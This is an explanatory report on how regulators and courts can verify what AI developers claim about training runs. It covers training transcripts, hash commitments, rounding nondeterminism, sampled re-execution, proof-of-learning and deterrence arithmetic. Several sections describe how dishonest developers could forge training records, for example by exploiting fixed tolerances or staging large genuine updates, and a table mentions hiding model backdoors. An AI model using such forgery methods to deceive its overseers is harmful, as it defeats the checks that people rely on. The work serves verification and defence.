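# What a dishonest AI developer may want to fake about training, and what regulators need to verify

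## How a training run is recorded and checked

Verification of AI training means checking, from outside, what a developer says about how it produced a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification more broadly, as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about a system's development, behavior, capabilities and safety. It lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. The prover, usually the developer, makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. The verifier may be a court, a customer, a regulator or the other side of a treaty. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, and those numbers alone make it hard to work out what data and how much computation went into training. So the verifier needs records from the training itself and a way to test whether they are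 true.

### What happens during training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch, a small sample of the training data, runs the model on it and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. It then works out the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase in the loss, and moves all the weights a little the opposite way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the update as

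W_new = W_old − η × gradient

where W stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets how far they move. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch. The image-recognition networks in their experiments went through 200 epochs of 390 steps each, which makes 78,000 updates.

Each update depends only on the weights just before it, the batch and the settings. Someone who has those can repeat step 40,000 without repeating the 39,999 steps before it, and most methods of checking training rely on this.

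Training has two random parts, the starting weights and the order of the data. The computer draws both from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Recording the seed and the generator is therefore enough to recreate the draws.

One of the few training runs with a complete public record comes from Gensyn, a company that builds training services out of many untrusted machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training took 80,957 steps and just under 28 days on 48 GPUs, the parallel processors used for nearly all AI training.

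### How much computation a run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the developer spends on a run. A common estimate needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The estimate omits some work, notably the comparisons that a language model makes between tokens in the same passage. As a rough indication of the error, the speed and chip-utilization figures that Donaghy and colleagues report for OPEN-1B imply about 11.2 billion operations per token, while the rule gives 9.7 billion, about 14% fewer.

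The running example from here on is a developer who declares a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who holds the weights can count the parameters. The token count is harder to check because the size of the weights file doesn't depend on it. If the developer actually used 30 trillion tokens, the true figure is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, and the difference matters wherever a law imposes duties above a compute threshold.

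### The transcript

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partway through training, mainly so they can resume after a failure. Gensyn's engineers had to restart their run from a checkpoint several times. To resume exactly, a checkpoint must also hold the running averages that most training methods keep for every weight. At the numerical precision Gensyn used, the 70-billion-parameter example would need about 140 gigabytes for the weights and 560 for the averages, so a thousand checkpoints would fill about 700 terabytes.

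A training transcript records a run's checkpoints and everything needed to get from one to the next. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define it as the training data in order, the settings (model design, training method, seeds and, where possible, details of software and hardware) and the sequence of checkpoints that ends in the final weights. The training between two neighboring checkpoints is called a segment, and its length varies a good deal. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run, while Gensyn saved one every 100 steps. Gensyn also published its data and code, which a commercial developer would rarely do. Choi and colleagues instead assume that the verifier can see the developer's secrets and will keep them confidential.

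A prover who can still edit the transcript when the verifier's questions arrive can fit the answers to the questions. Commitments prevent this by fixing the transcript's contents beforehand. They rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The prover hands over the fingerprint at a fixed date and the file later, and the verifier recomputes the fingerprint to check that they match. For thousands of checkpoints, the prover can build a Merkle tree by hashing the fingerprints together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint stands for all of them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses Merkle trees to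 settle disputes between a trainer and an auditor who has repeated the training. Each comparison of their trees halves the range of checkpoints where the two could first disagree, so about ten comparisons find the first disagreement among a thousand checkpoints.

Jia and colleagues also require a fingerprint of every data batch in the record, because a prover could otherwise invent the checkpoints first and later construct data that seem to lead from one to the next. Choi and colleagues go further and calculate the seed from a hash of the whole dataset plus a small random number that the prover picks. Altering one data point then reshuffles all the data, and the prover can no longer freely choose a convenient starting point. A commitment proves that the record has not changed since a certain date, but the record may already have been false on that date.

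### Why honest runs disagree

A verifier who repeats a segment will usually get slightly different weights from those in the transcript, even when the prover is honest. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

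A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava and colleagues point out that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. Donaghy and colleagues add that some processors multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Fixing the seed and the software version does not remove these differences. Srivastava and colleagues fixed both, also switched on the software's deterministic settings, and still got different trained models from three types of NVIDIA GPU.

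The discrepancies start out tiny but grow, because every step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image network by repeating training from the same starting weights with the same batches. They expressed the gap between the original and repeated models as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently. The gap was about 0.001 after one step and about 0.96 after the whole run, so the repeated model ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained one would. Deterministic settings cut the full-run figure to 0.57 for that network, but they made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They brought no such reduction for a bigger network.

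This is why verifiers compare short segments and allow a tolerance, a maximum gap between the weights they get by repeating a segment and the weights the developer declared. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest gap that honest repetition produces and well below the distance between unrelated models. Choi and colleagues scale the gap by how far the weights moved during the segment, which makes early and late segments comparable. Too tight a tolerance fails honest developers, while a loose one leaves room for cheating. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how GPUs round, raises the possibility that a malicious provider could use the tolerance to make small but harmful changes, and Srivastava and colleagues attribute known forgeries of training records partly to this tolerance.

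Several groups have tried to do without the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer work at higher precision and log which way it rounded the doubtful cases, so that an auditor on another GPU can round them the same way. They got exact agreement on models of up to 117 million parameters. Gensyn forces every machine to add in the same order, so anyone can repeat any step of OPEN-1B on an ordinary computer and get identical bits. Its training ran about five times slower than a standard implementation on the same machines. *Hawkeye* reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, without changing the training code. It matched large matrix multiplications exactly, provided the verifier knew which GPU had done the original work. None of these methods has been demonstrated at close to 70 billion parameters, so a tolerance still seems unavoidable for the running example.

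### Ways to check the record

Re-execution means running a declared stretch of training again and comparing the results. Choi and colleagues note that to repeat everything, a government verifier would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together, so in routine checks the verifier repeats only a sample. If the running example is cut into 1,000 segments, each holds 15 billion tokens and takes 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is already more than the whole of OPEN-1B by the same estimate. Repeating 20 of them takes 2% of the original run's compute. If the prover faked 100 segments, and a faked segment always fails when repeated, 20 random picks hit at least one with a probability of about 88%. If the prover faked only 10, the probability falls to about 18%. Jia and colleagues therefore pick the segments where the weights moved most, as part of proof-of-learning, their protocol for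 showing that a party did the computation behind a model. Choi and colleagues run statistical tests that need little compute on every segment and re-execute only the suspicious ones. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, chain together a signed record of every update and replay a random few, with a slowdown of at most 1.19 times on a model of 2 billion parameters. Their fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the signing program.

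A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. The prover commits to the data and the final weights, then computes a proof that the stated procedure produces those weights from that data. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Proofs of this general kind usually take far less work to check than the original computation, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, and under standard assumptions the chance of forging one is negligible. Proofs of training suit a prover who will not show its data to anyone, although Liu and Sharma judge current versions usually too slow to be practical. The proof covers only what the prover committed to, so it would not reveal a second, undeclared run on other machines.

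Hardware can also supply evidence. In attestation, a protected part of the chip signs a statement of which program it ran on which inputs, using a key that the developer should not be able to reach. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee. Metering is a cruder method, in which a counter records how long and how hard the chips worked. Network records show the traffic between machines, which helps identify large training runs because their many chips constantly share gradients, as OPEN-1B's six machines did at every step. A verifier can use meters and traffic logs to detect a big training job even when the developer declared none, but these records give little information about the data and cover only the chips that the verifier knows about.

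### What a dishonest prover may want to fake

A prover may want to claim someone else's model as its own, for instance after stealing the weights. It may want credit or payment for training work it never did. It may want to hide some of its computing to keep the declared total below a legal threshold. It may want to hide its use of data that a law, license or agreement prohibits. Or it may want to present a model as original when it was made from another one, either by training the existing weights a little further (fine-tuning) or by training a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation).

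## Stating the claim: what the lie would be and what the liar can afford

A test that exposes one of these lies can be useless against another. Before choosing a test, the verifier needs to know whether the lie would make a figure too high or too low, and whether the developer claims that something happened or that it did not. The verifier also needs to know whether the claim covers one model or everything the developer ran, and whether cheating would save the developer money or cost extra.

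### Overstatement and understatement

The developer in the running example, who declares 15 trillion tokens, could be lying in either direction. It may have stopped at 10 trillion after a customer paid for 15 trillion, or used 30 trillion and want to appear to stay below a compute threshold. The same company may want to give investors a high figure and a regulator a low one. A commitment that both audiences can see would prevent it from giving them different figures.

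A developer overstates its training if it claims work that never took place or passes off a stolen model, which someone else trained, as its own. Hiding compute or prohibited data understates the training. A developer that presents a derived model as original does both, because it leaves out the earlier model and exaggerates its own share of the work.

Overstatements are generally easier to test, because the verifier can look for traces of whatever the developer declared. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier can measure this for declared text but not for text that the developer withheld. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer could skip some of the declared data and train on undeclared data instead. Their tests would check for the skipped data. The declared token count and compute would still be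 correct, but the description of the data would be false, so the verifier has to determine separately for each quantity whether the developer might be overstating or understating it.

### Completeness

A developer can show that something happened with evidence of that one event, but to show that something did not happen, it needs evidence about every place where it could have happened. Such a negative claim depends on completeness, meaning that the developer declared everything relevant. Declarations can be incomplete even if each one is true.

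A training record can be incomplete. The developer may have trained on extra data between two checkpoints of the declared run, or started from the weights of an earlier model, whose data and compute then belong in the record as well. For the second case, Jia and colleagues propose a "chain of trust", in which a prover who starts from existing weights must also supply a proof for those weights, and so on back to a random start. The chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for its links. If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a model with three earlier models in its chain passes only about 81% of the time, so an honest developer is more likely to fail when the chain is long.

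A developer may also have training runs it doesn't declare. Suppose it declares its 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run with an accurate transcript, but trains a second model with twice the compute in another data center. The transcript will pass every test because it describes the first run correctly. To find the second run, the verifier needs something like compute accounting, which compares declared workloads with the total capacity of a known set of chips.

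How many training runs the verifier must account for depends on the wording of the rule. A court deciding who trained a particular model can mostly look at just that model's history. If a law limits the compute used for any single model, another run matters only if it contributed to that model, for instance by producing its training data. If the law caps the total compute a developer or country uses for training, every run matters.

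### Six objectives for a verifier

Choi and colleagues list six uses for a training transcript and give the attacker's motive and a definition of success for each. In the table, n is the number of data points the developer declares. The last column, which is not in their list, gives the closest of the five goals.

| What the verifier checks | Why a developer would cheat | What a successful test does | Closest goal |
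|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model trained on a disallowed kind of data, such as material on writing cyber exploits | To claim that the model lacks an ability and so avoid scrutiny | Confirms that training did not include a further k × n points from a different source | Hiding prohibited data |
| Whether the model trained on more data than a set amount | To avoid oversight that depends on compute | Detects training on more than k × n points, for some k above 1 | Hiding compute |
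| Whether training started from an earlier model's weights | To hide data or compute, or to save compute by copying | Makes it cryptographically hard to build a transcript in which those weights pass as a valid start | Passing off a fine-tuned copy; hiding compute |
| Whether the model has a backdoor, an improbable input that sets off forbidden behavior | To hide capabilities or keep unauthorized access to deployed systems | Lets auditors find backdoors reliably from the code or data | Hiding prohibited data, in part |
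| Whether the model trained on at least a set amount of data | To save compute, or to avoid training on required data | Detects training on fewer than c × n points, for some c below 1 | Claiming work never done; claiming someone else's model, in part |
| Whether the model trained on one particular data point | To use copyrighted or uncurated material, or to obscure what went in | Detects whether the model trained on that point | Hiding prohibited data |

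The sizes of the multipliers k and c matter a lot. Suppose a law imposes duties starting at 10^25 FLOP. The model in the running example reaches that threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens, which is 1.59 times the declared number. A test that works only when k is 2 or more would catch a developer who used 30 trillion tokens but miss one who used 25 trillion, which is also over the threshold. To detect prohibited data, a test may have to work at a tiny multiplier, because a banned collection of a billion tokens would add less than 0.01% to the 15 trillion declared.

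Choi and colleagues expect that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. They also say their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, so the table includes things that somebody still has to work out how to do.

In the objective about starting weights, Choi and colleagues treat two sets of weights as the same if they differ only in the order of the neurons within each layer. Reordering a layer's artificial neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. A thief could therefore shuffle them so that the copied weights look unrelated to the originals when someone compares the two files number by number.

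The list covers some of the five goals badly. Ownership appears only as a reason to check that enough training took place, but a stolen model was fully trained, and a court needs to know who trained it. Distillation is missing. A developer can start from random weights, truthfully declare the amount of data and compute, and lie only about which model generated the training text. The verifier could treat another model's outputs as a disallowed kind of data, but would still have to recognize them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in proof-of-learning, which cannot connect a model to a surrogate trained to imitate it.

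The six objectives cover compute only partly. Counting the data points used to train one model can reveal that a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens but declared 15 trillion. The count leaves out abandoned runs, compute used to generate training data, and other models. All six objectives start from a particular model, so none of them addresses whether a developer has declared all of its compute.

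### Two definitions of a successful forgery

Jia and colleagues define security for proof-of-learning by comparing costs. Let C_T be the cost of honest training and C_A the cost of producing a false record that passes. Both can vary from one attempt to the next, so the requirement applies to their expected values:

E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

The paper calls a forged record a "dishonest spoof" if it passes verification and takes fewer resources to produce than the original training. The protocol is meant to prevent these. A forgery that takes at least as many resources as the original training is an "honest spoof", which the paper doesn't count as a failure. The paper assumes the forger has the weights, the model design, the settings and the whole dataset, but not the trainer's random choices, and it considers four kinds of spoof that such a forger might attempt.

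This definition is sensible for the problems it was written for. A company that hires outside machines to do its training wants to know that it is getting the work it pays for, and a worker has no reason to fake the work if faking it takes more computation than doing it. The definition also suits ordinary model theft, because a thief saves no computation by stealing weights if creating a convincing history for them takes as much as training from scratch.

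For proof-of-training-data, Choi and colleagues set no such limit on what the forger spends. Their formal definition begins with an honest run:

(W\*, J\*) = P(D\*, M\*, c₁)

Here P is the procedure that the prover follows. D\* is the true dataset in order, M\* the settings, c₁ the unavoidable hardware noise and W\* the final weights. J\* is the "witness", the evidence that the prover keeps from the run, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. A valid protocol must meet two conditions:

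1. The verifier accepts the true record (D\*, M\*, J\*) for the weights W\* with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
2. For every computationally feasible adversary who offers a false record (D, M, J) with D ≠ D\*, the verifier rejects that record for W\* with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, should be small. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the lie is only about how they were produced. The adversary may use everything from the true run, including its data, settings and checkpoints, as a developer lying about its own model could. "Computationally feasible" rules out attacks that no computer could finish in a reasonable time, such as breaking a good hash function, but allows an attack that takes ten times as much computation as the training did.

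The second condition applies only to false data, so a developer who reports the right data but the wrong learning rate has not produced a forgery in this sense. Choi and colleagues distinguish their problem from one where the verifier must also confirm the training settings.

They also call proof-of-training-data strictly harder than proof-of-learning, because anyone who knows the size of the dataset can calculate the compute. This is right about the amount of work, but proof-of-training-data doesn't establish who trained the model. A thief who steals the complete transcript along with the weights can present the true dataset and pass. To guard against this, the trainer in Jia and colleagues' scheme encrypts the proof, signs it and publishes it with a date.

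Nobody has shown that a practical protocol meets the second condition in full. Choi and colleagues say the theory of deep learning is too immature for such a proof, so they test their protocol against a range of attacks instead. In some, the prover leaves out declared data, adds undeclared data or joins checkpoints from separate runs. In others, the prover looks for a different dataset and starting point that would lead to the same final weights.

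Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger who searches for a convenient starting point has almost no chance of finding one that leads to the weights they want. A layer with b neurons has b! equivalent arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits for 1,000 neurons. With the usual random starts, training is equally likely to end in any of the arrangements of a given solution. The argument holds only if the arrangements lie far apart, which is not always true. In a model with a single linear layer, every start leads to roughly the same final weights, so a forger can easily find one that works. Choi and colleagues leave open which assumption would exclude such cases for larger networks.

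### When the liar will pay more than the honest cost

The difference between the definitions matters most when the liar isn't trying to save money. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $10 million, but actually uses 30 trillion. If cost is proportional to tokens, the developer has spent $20 million before forging anything. A proof that it did at least $10 million worth of training would be correct, but the regulator needs to know that it did no more than that.

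A developer that trained on prohibited data has a similar reason to spend money on a lie. Suppose it used material that its license forbids, and a convincing false history for the finished weights would cost $30 million, three times the price of an honest run. Because of that price, the cost-based definition counts this as an honest spoof, and a protocol that accepts it still does what its designers promised. If the material brings in an extra $200 million in sales, the developer is still $170 million ahead. A government that wants a military advantage might accept a far worse ratio of cost to benefit.

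A contractor who skips work is in the opposite position, because it gains only the money it saves. It has no reason to forge if the forgery costs more than the skipped training. Ownership disputes fall between the two. Most thieves want to avoid the cost of training, but a claimant who expects a court to award more than that cost could profit even from a forgery that costs more than training.

A protocol's guarantee that forging a record costs at least as much as training therefore reassures the contractor's customer. It does little to reassure a regulator worried about hidden data or compute, who needs evidence that even a well-funded forger would fail.

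### Deterrence and the covert adversary

A developer able to produce a forgery may still be unwilling to risk discovery. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a type of cheat now common in work on verifying AI. The paper concerns cryptography in which several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs. Designers of such protocols had usually assumed either parties who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or malicious parties who will do anything. A covert adversary will break any rule but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and institutions unwilling to risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation.

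The deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, measures protection. Roughly, if a party attempts to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε. The factor has to apply to attempts rather than to all runs, because a party that cheats in 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of them.

This approach is attractive because it is more efficient. In their protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give about 9/10. A verifier who reruns a random sample of training segments relies on much the same idea.

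Aumann and Lindell observe that a cheat may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefits. In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence is

chance of detection × penalty > gain

In one example, a contractor is paid $10 million for the 1,000-segment run and would have to return the whole sum if caught skipping segments. Each skipped segment saves $10,000. In another, a developer hides prohibited data worth $200 million and faces a penalty of $500 million. In both cases the verifier repeats 20 random segments. As calculated earlier, the chance of detection is 88% if 100 segments are false and 18% if 10 are.

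| Case | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection | Chance × penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor skips 100 segments | $1 million | $10 million | 88% | $8.8 million | Yes |
| Contractor skips 10 segments | $0.1 million | $10 million | 18% | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Developer hides data in 100 segments | $200 million | $500 million | 88% | $440 million | Yes |
| Developer hides data in 10 segments | $200 million | $500 million | 18% | $90 million | No |

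Cheating on a smaller scale doesn't help the contractor, because its gain shrinks with the number of false segments. The developer may get the full benefit from only a few, since ten segments hold 150 billion tokens. To deter the developer, the verifier needs a detection chance above 40%, which means repeating about 50 segments, or 5% of the run. This assumes that a segment with hidden data always fails when repeated, but a small addition might not cause a large enough discrepancy. If the penalty were only $50 million, no amount of checking would satisfy the condition.

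So far the calculation has let the developer keep its gain after being caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting bank robbers keep the money, and their strongest definition requires that a detected cheat gains nothing. If a regulator can take the whole gain away, for example by forcing the developer to withdraw the model and hand over its profits, the condition becomes

chance of detection × (penalty + gain) > gain

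If a developer that is caught loses the $200 million gain and also pays the $50 million penalty, a detection chance above 80% is enough to deter the lie. But confiscation works better for sales revenue than for a military advantage or knowledge that has already spread.

A dishonest party can also choose when to cheat. Aumann and Lindell found that under their weakest definition, a party could behave honestly in most cases and cheat only when the other side's secrets made the risk worthwhile. A developer with many training runs can do something similar, so the penalty and the amount of checking have to be enough to deter cheating on its most tempting run, which may be far more tempting than the average one.

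Deterrence also depends on what happens after a test fails. Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties practically never be accused of cheating, since otherwise anyone caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol. This requirement is hard to meet when rounding makes honest training runs differ. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating a failed segment several times to see whether the declared weights fall clearly outside the normal spread.

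Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, worries that covert adversaries, including rival states under an AI agreement, could use unexplained rounding differences as an excuse. When running models rather than training them, Cankaya got identical bits from repeated calculations by fixing the hardware type, software versions and batch size, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Where results repeat exactly, a developer can't blame a mismatch on rounding.

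The verifier may also have to convince somebody else before any penalty follows. Asharov and Orlandi point out in *Calling out Cheaters* that in the basic covert model, an honest party can notice cheating without being able to prove it to a judge. They propose protocols that produce evidence outsiders can check. A private finding may be enough to start with for a regulator who can impose fines directly, but a customer or treaty partner who has to persuade a court or other governments needs this kind of evidence.

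## Deciding who trained a disputed model

Suppose two companies each claim to have trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the running example, and both give the court identical copies of the weights. One company trained the model. The other got the weights from one of the trainer's employees, or downloaded a version that the trainer had released for academic use only. Having the weights doesn't show who trained the model, so the court has to look for something that only the trainer has. The obvious candidate is a history of the training, but the thief will try to invent one.

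### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning partly for this kind of dispute. The trainer keeps a log of regular checkpoints, the training settings, and a list and hash of the data points in every batch. The trainer publishes the log encrypted, signed and dated, so a thief who copies it can't read it or claim to have published it first.

In a dispute, the verifier first checks the starting weights. Fresh weights come from one of a few well-known random distributions, and the verifier can use a standard statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to check whether each layer's weights plausibly came from the declared one. In the experiments, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps for the smaller network and one step for the larger, when both were still barely better than guessing. A thief therefore can't easily pass off trained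 weights as random starting weights.

The verifier then goes through the log one epoch at a time, ranks the recorded updates by size and repeats the largest few. Honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who wants to save work usually has to make a few large ones. Jia and colleagues tested this on a forged log that used one false step to join a genuine training run from a random start to the stolen weights. That step was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, and repeating the largest update in each epoch exposed it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

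To repeat a step, the verifier needs the data. Let S be the number of steps in an epoch, E the number of epochs, k the number of steps between checkpoints and Q the number of updates that the verifier repeats per epoch. The expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each and a checkpoint at every step, a verifier who checks five steps per epoch repeats 1.3% of the training but sees about 92% of the images, because each epoch goes through all of them again in a new order. Disclosure is less of a problem when a language model is trained on its text only once. But that run has a single epoch, so the verifier would check only five steps in total and would need a different rule for how many to check.

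Jia and colleagues list four kinds of spoof that might be tried by a thief who has the weights and the dataset but not the trainer's random choices.

| Spoof | What the thief tries to produce | Why Jia and colleagues expected it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the trainer's log | Without the random choices, and with different rounding noise, the thief has almost no chance of following the same path |
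| Stochastic | A different but valid log that ends in the same weights | Working backward from the weights seems to take at least as much computation as training |
| Structurally correct | A log with invalid steps that passes anyway | The invalid steps should be among the largest, which the verifier repeats |
| Distillation-based | A valid log for an altered version of the model that performs about as well | The altered model's history leads back to the stolen weights, for which the thief has no proof |

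The argument against stochastic spoofs is incomplete. To work backward, the thief has to find, for each step, earlier weights that training would turn into the current ones, and checking even one guess takes a gradient calculation. Jia and colleagues conjecture that working backward always takes at least as much computation as training, but they haven't proved it. In a small experiment, they took models trained for 50 steps and worked back through all 50. The weights they reached failed the test for a random start.

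### Cheap forgeries

Zhang and colleagues soon reported forgeries that took less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues agreed with the conclusion but disputed the evidence. One of the reported attacks worked for neither team, and another succeeded only if the verifier chose loose settings. Fang's team, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, then broke the protocol more thoroughly.

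They point out that the verifier relies on the log having two properties. Validity means that training could have produced every recorded step. Precedence means that someone who has only the finished weights can't construct a valid log for less than the cost of training.

Validity failed because Jia and colleagues had used one fixed tolerance for rounding noise throughout the run. Fang and colleagues produced logs in which every recorded change was smaller than that tolerance, so the verifier's result from repeating any step was close enough to pass. The logs passed even when the verifier repeated every step, although no training had taken place between the checkpoints.

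These forgeries took very little compute. The paper measures compute in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on its input. Honest training takes about three per step. The attack by Zhang and colleagues took at least 44 per step, so it could save work only if the forged log was much shorter than the real one. The new attack took at most one per checkpoint, however many steps lay between checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 390 steps, honest training takes about 1,170 forward passes for each one the forger needs.

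Fang and colleagues worked with two image networks, the smaller of which has about 270,000 weights. The model in the running example is about 260,000 times larger than that. If their count carried over to this model, a false history with 1,000 checkpoints would take about 7 × 10^13 operations, compared with 6.3 × 10^24 for actually training the model. This extrapolation applies only to a verifier who still uses a fixed tolerance.

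Checking only the largest updates created another weakness. In this experiment, the verifier repeated the five largest updates in each epoch. The forger had included exactly five large, genuine updates per epoch, so the verifier checked only those and none of the rest of the log, which was false. Jia and colleagues had anticipated a similar attack and suggested adding random checks. These would probably have helped, since a verifier who looked beyond the five largest updates did find invalid steps.

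Fang and colleagues also found a partial repair. They let the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved, much as Choi and colleagues do. They accepted a step only if the error was smaller than both the recorded movement and the repeated one, so a tiny step got only a tiny tolerance. It follows geometrically that the two movements must be within 60 degrees of each other, which matters because a step in the opposite direction would make the model worse. The rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues couldn't show that it would stop future attacks.

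Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts 99% of honest repetitions of a given step, but finding it requires knowing how rounding noise behaves on that hardware, with that software, at that stage of training. Selective checking also depends on knowledge that nobody has. It would be as good as checking everything if the verifier could choose a few steps that always include an invalid one whenever the log contains any. Choosing them requires knowing which updates depend on which others, and researchers who study training methods haven't worked that out.

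Precedence held up better, but it is also unproven. A deep network's loss has many low points where training can end, unlike the single-layer model mentioned earlier, where training reaches roughly the same weights from any start. Learning theorists don't yet know whether finding a training path to one of these low points takes less computation if the low point is already known. A proof that proof-of-learning is secure would have to solve this open problem.

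Fang and colleagues tried to break precedence and failed. Two networks trained independently with the same design and data ended up farther apart than either was from zero, so nobody is likely to reach the stolen weights by chance. The team then looked for training images that would pull a new model toward the stolen one. None of the original images did so at the two stages they show, before training and after 200 epochs. When they created new images, the ones that moved the model toward the stolen weights tended to hinder normal training. This is encouraging for an honest owner, but it is only one team's search, and the team expects that advances in learning theory could produce better attacks. They also looked only for forgeries that take less computation than training, so the result is less reassuring about a claimant with a large budget.

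### Comparing rival records

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, tried to classify the plausible forgeries before designing a test. They had just defeated another scheme, which judges a list of checkpoints by six statistical properties without looking at training data. With a checkpoint every five epochs, a genuine and a forged record had the same value for five of the properties. The sixth, the largest change between neighboring checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the genuine record and 0.019 for the forged one.

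Chang and colleagues assume a stronger thief than the one in proof-of-learning, one who may even know the trainer's seed. They divide the serious attacks into two classes. In algorithm manipulation, the thief uses realistic data but a training program that steers toward the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had ruled this out because the verifier would notice the steering in the declared method, but Chang and colleagues assume that the thief submits a finished program whose inner workings are hard to inspect. In data fabrication, the declared program may be ordinary, but it didn't produce the checkpoints, and no realistic data would lead from one checkpoint to the next.

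Both classes leave a weaker connection between the checkpoints and realistic data. For algorithm manipulation, Chang and colleagues express this as an inequality:

I(data; checkpoints) in the honest record > I(data; checkpoints) in the forged record

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof assumes that, without using the stolen model, the thief can't train with less computation than the owner's method takes. It also assumes that finding data that produce a chosen update takes at least as much computation as a training step.

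Nobody can measure mutual information directly for objects as large as a list of checkpoints. The verifier instead tries to recover something like the training data from the record, using a technique called trajectory matching:

1. The verifier picks a stretch of the record and trains from its first checkpoint with the claimant's program, but on a small set of artificial images.
2. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the stretch and adjusts the images to shrink the gap. In the experiments this went on for 300 rounds, with a new stretch each time.
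3. The verifier trains three new networks on the finished images and measures their average accuracy on real test images.

If the record came from real training, the artificial images should pick up features of the real data, and the new networks should do fairly well. The claimant never has to reveal the training data. The verifier accepts the submitted record with the highest average accuracy.

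Chang and colleagues tested this on three networks and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). For each combination of network and collection, they made one honest record and seven forged ones. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the best forgery, so the honest record wins if the ratio is above 1.

| Images and network | Ratio with 100 artificial images | Ratio with the most artificial images (500 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for CIFAR-100) |
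|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 1.07 | 1.30 (1.16 in the paper's breakdown by attack) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | no result | 1.41 |

The honest record beat the forgeries every time when the number of artificial images was largest. With 100 images, it usually lost to at least one forgery, and in the worst case the forgery's accuracy was nearly double that of the honest record. The hardest forgery to beat was usually the one made by training a model for real while also pulling its weights toward the stolen ones, since this differs least from honest training. Forgeries made without training data were mostly easy to spot.

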